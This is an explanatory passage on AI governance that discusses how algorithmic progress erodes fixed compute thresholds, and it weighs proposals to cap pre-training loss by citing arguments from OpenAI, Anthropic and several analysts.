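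Catch-up progress makes any fixed compute threshold less effective against a particular danger. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a government has to lower the threshold tenfold every 2.1 years to keep covering models with that capability. At Scher's highest average, 60-fold a year, it would have to do so every seven months. A government that cares only about the most capable models has to raise the threshold instead, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

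In the essay *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers a stricter arrangement, in which governments ban training above a threshold and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Because better algorithms would weaken such a ban, Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The essay classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a published method.

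The explanations of algorithmic progress imply different effects for a limit on training runs. On the research view, researchers could keep making smaller runs more capable despite the limit, so restrictions on research would matter a great deal. On the scale view, a limit works better than past rates of catch-up suggest, because it also prevents the larger runs in which many innovations save the most compute. On the data view, existing models could undermine a limit, because developers could use a strong model to write training data for a small one. A rule that counted only the small model's compute would miss most of what went into it.

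In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that labs should instead compare models by their pre-training loss on text they haven't seen, and publishes OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity is another way to express loss. Labs could agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour adequately. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss accounts for better pre-training algorithms.

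Recent figures on OpenAI's pretraining loss are also relevant to forecasts of AI progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The loss is measured on OpenAI's own code, so the figures may not reflect other kinds of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that they may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Even if the change is real, loss alone can't show how much of it came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms.

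Differences in tokens and test data also make it hard to apply one loss limit to several companies, and pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of Anthropic's objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could use the wait to find better ways to train.

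A limit on loss could miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, the difference is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion.
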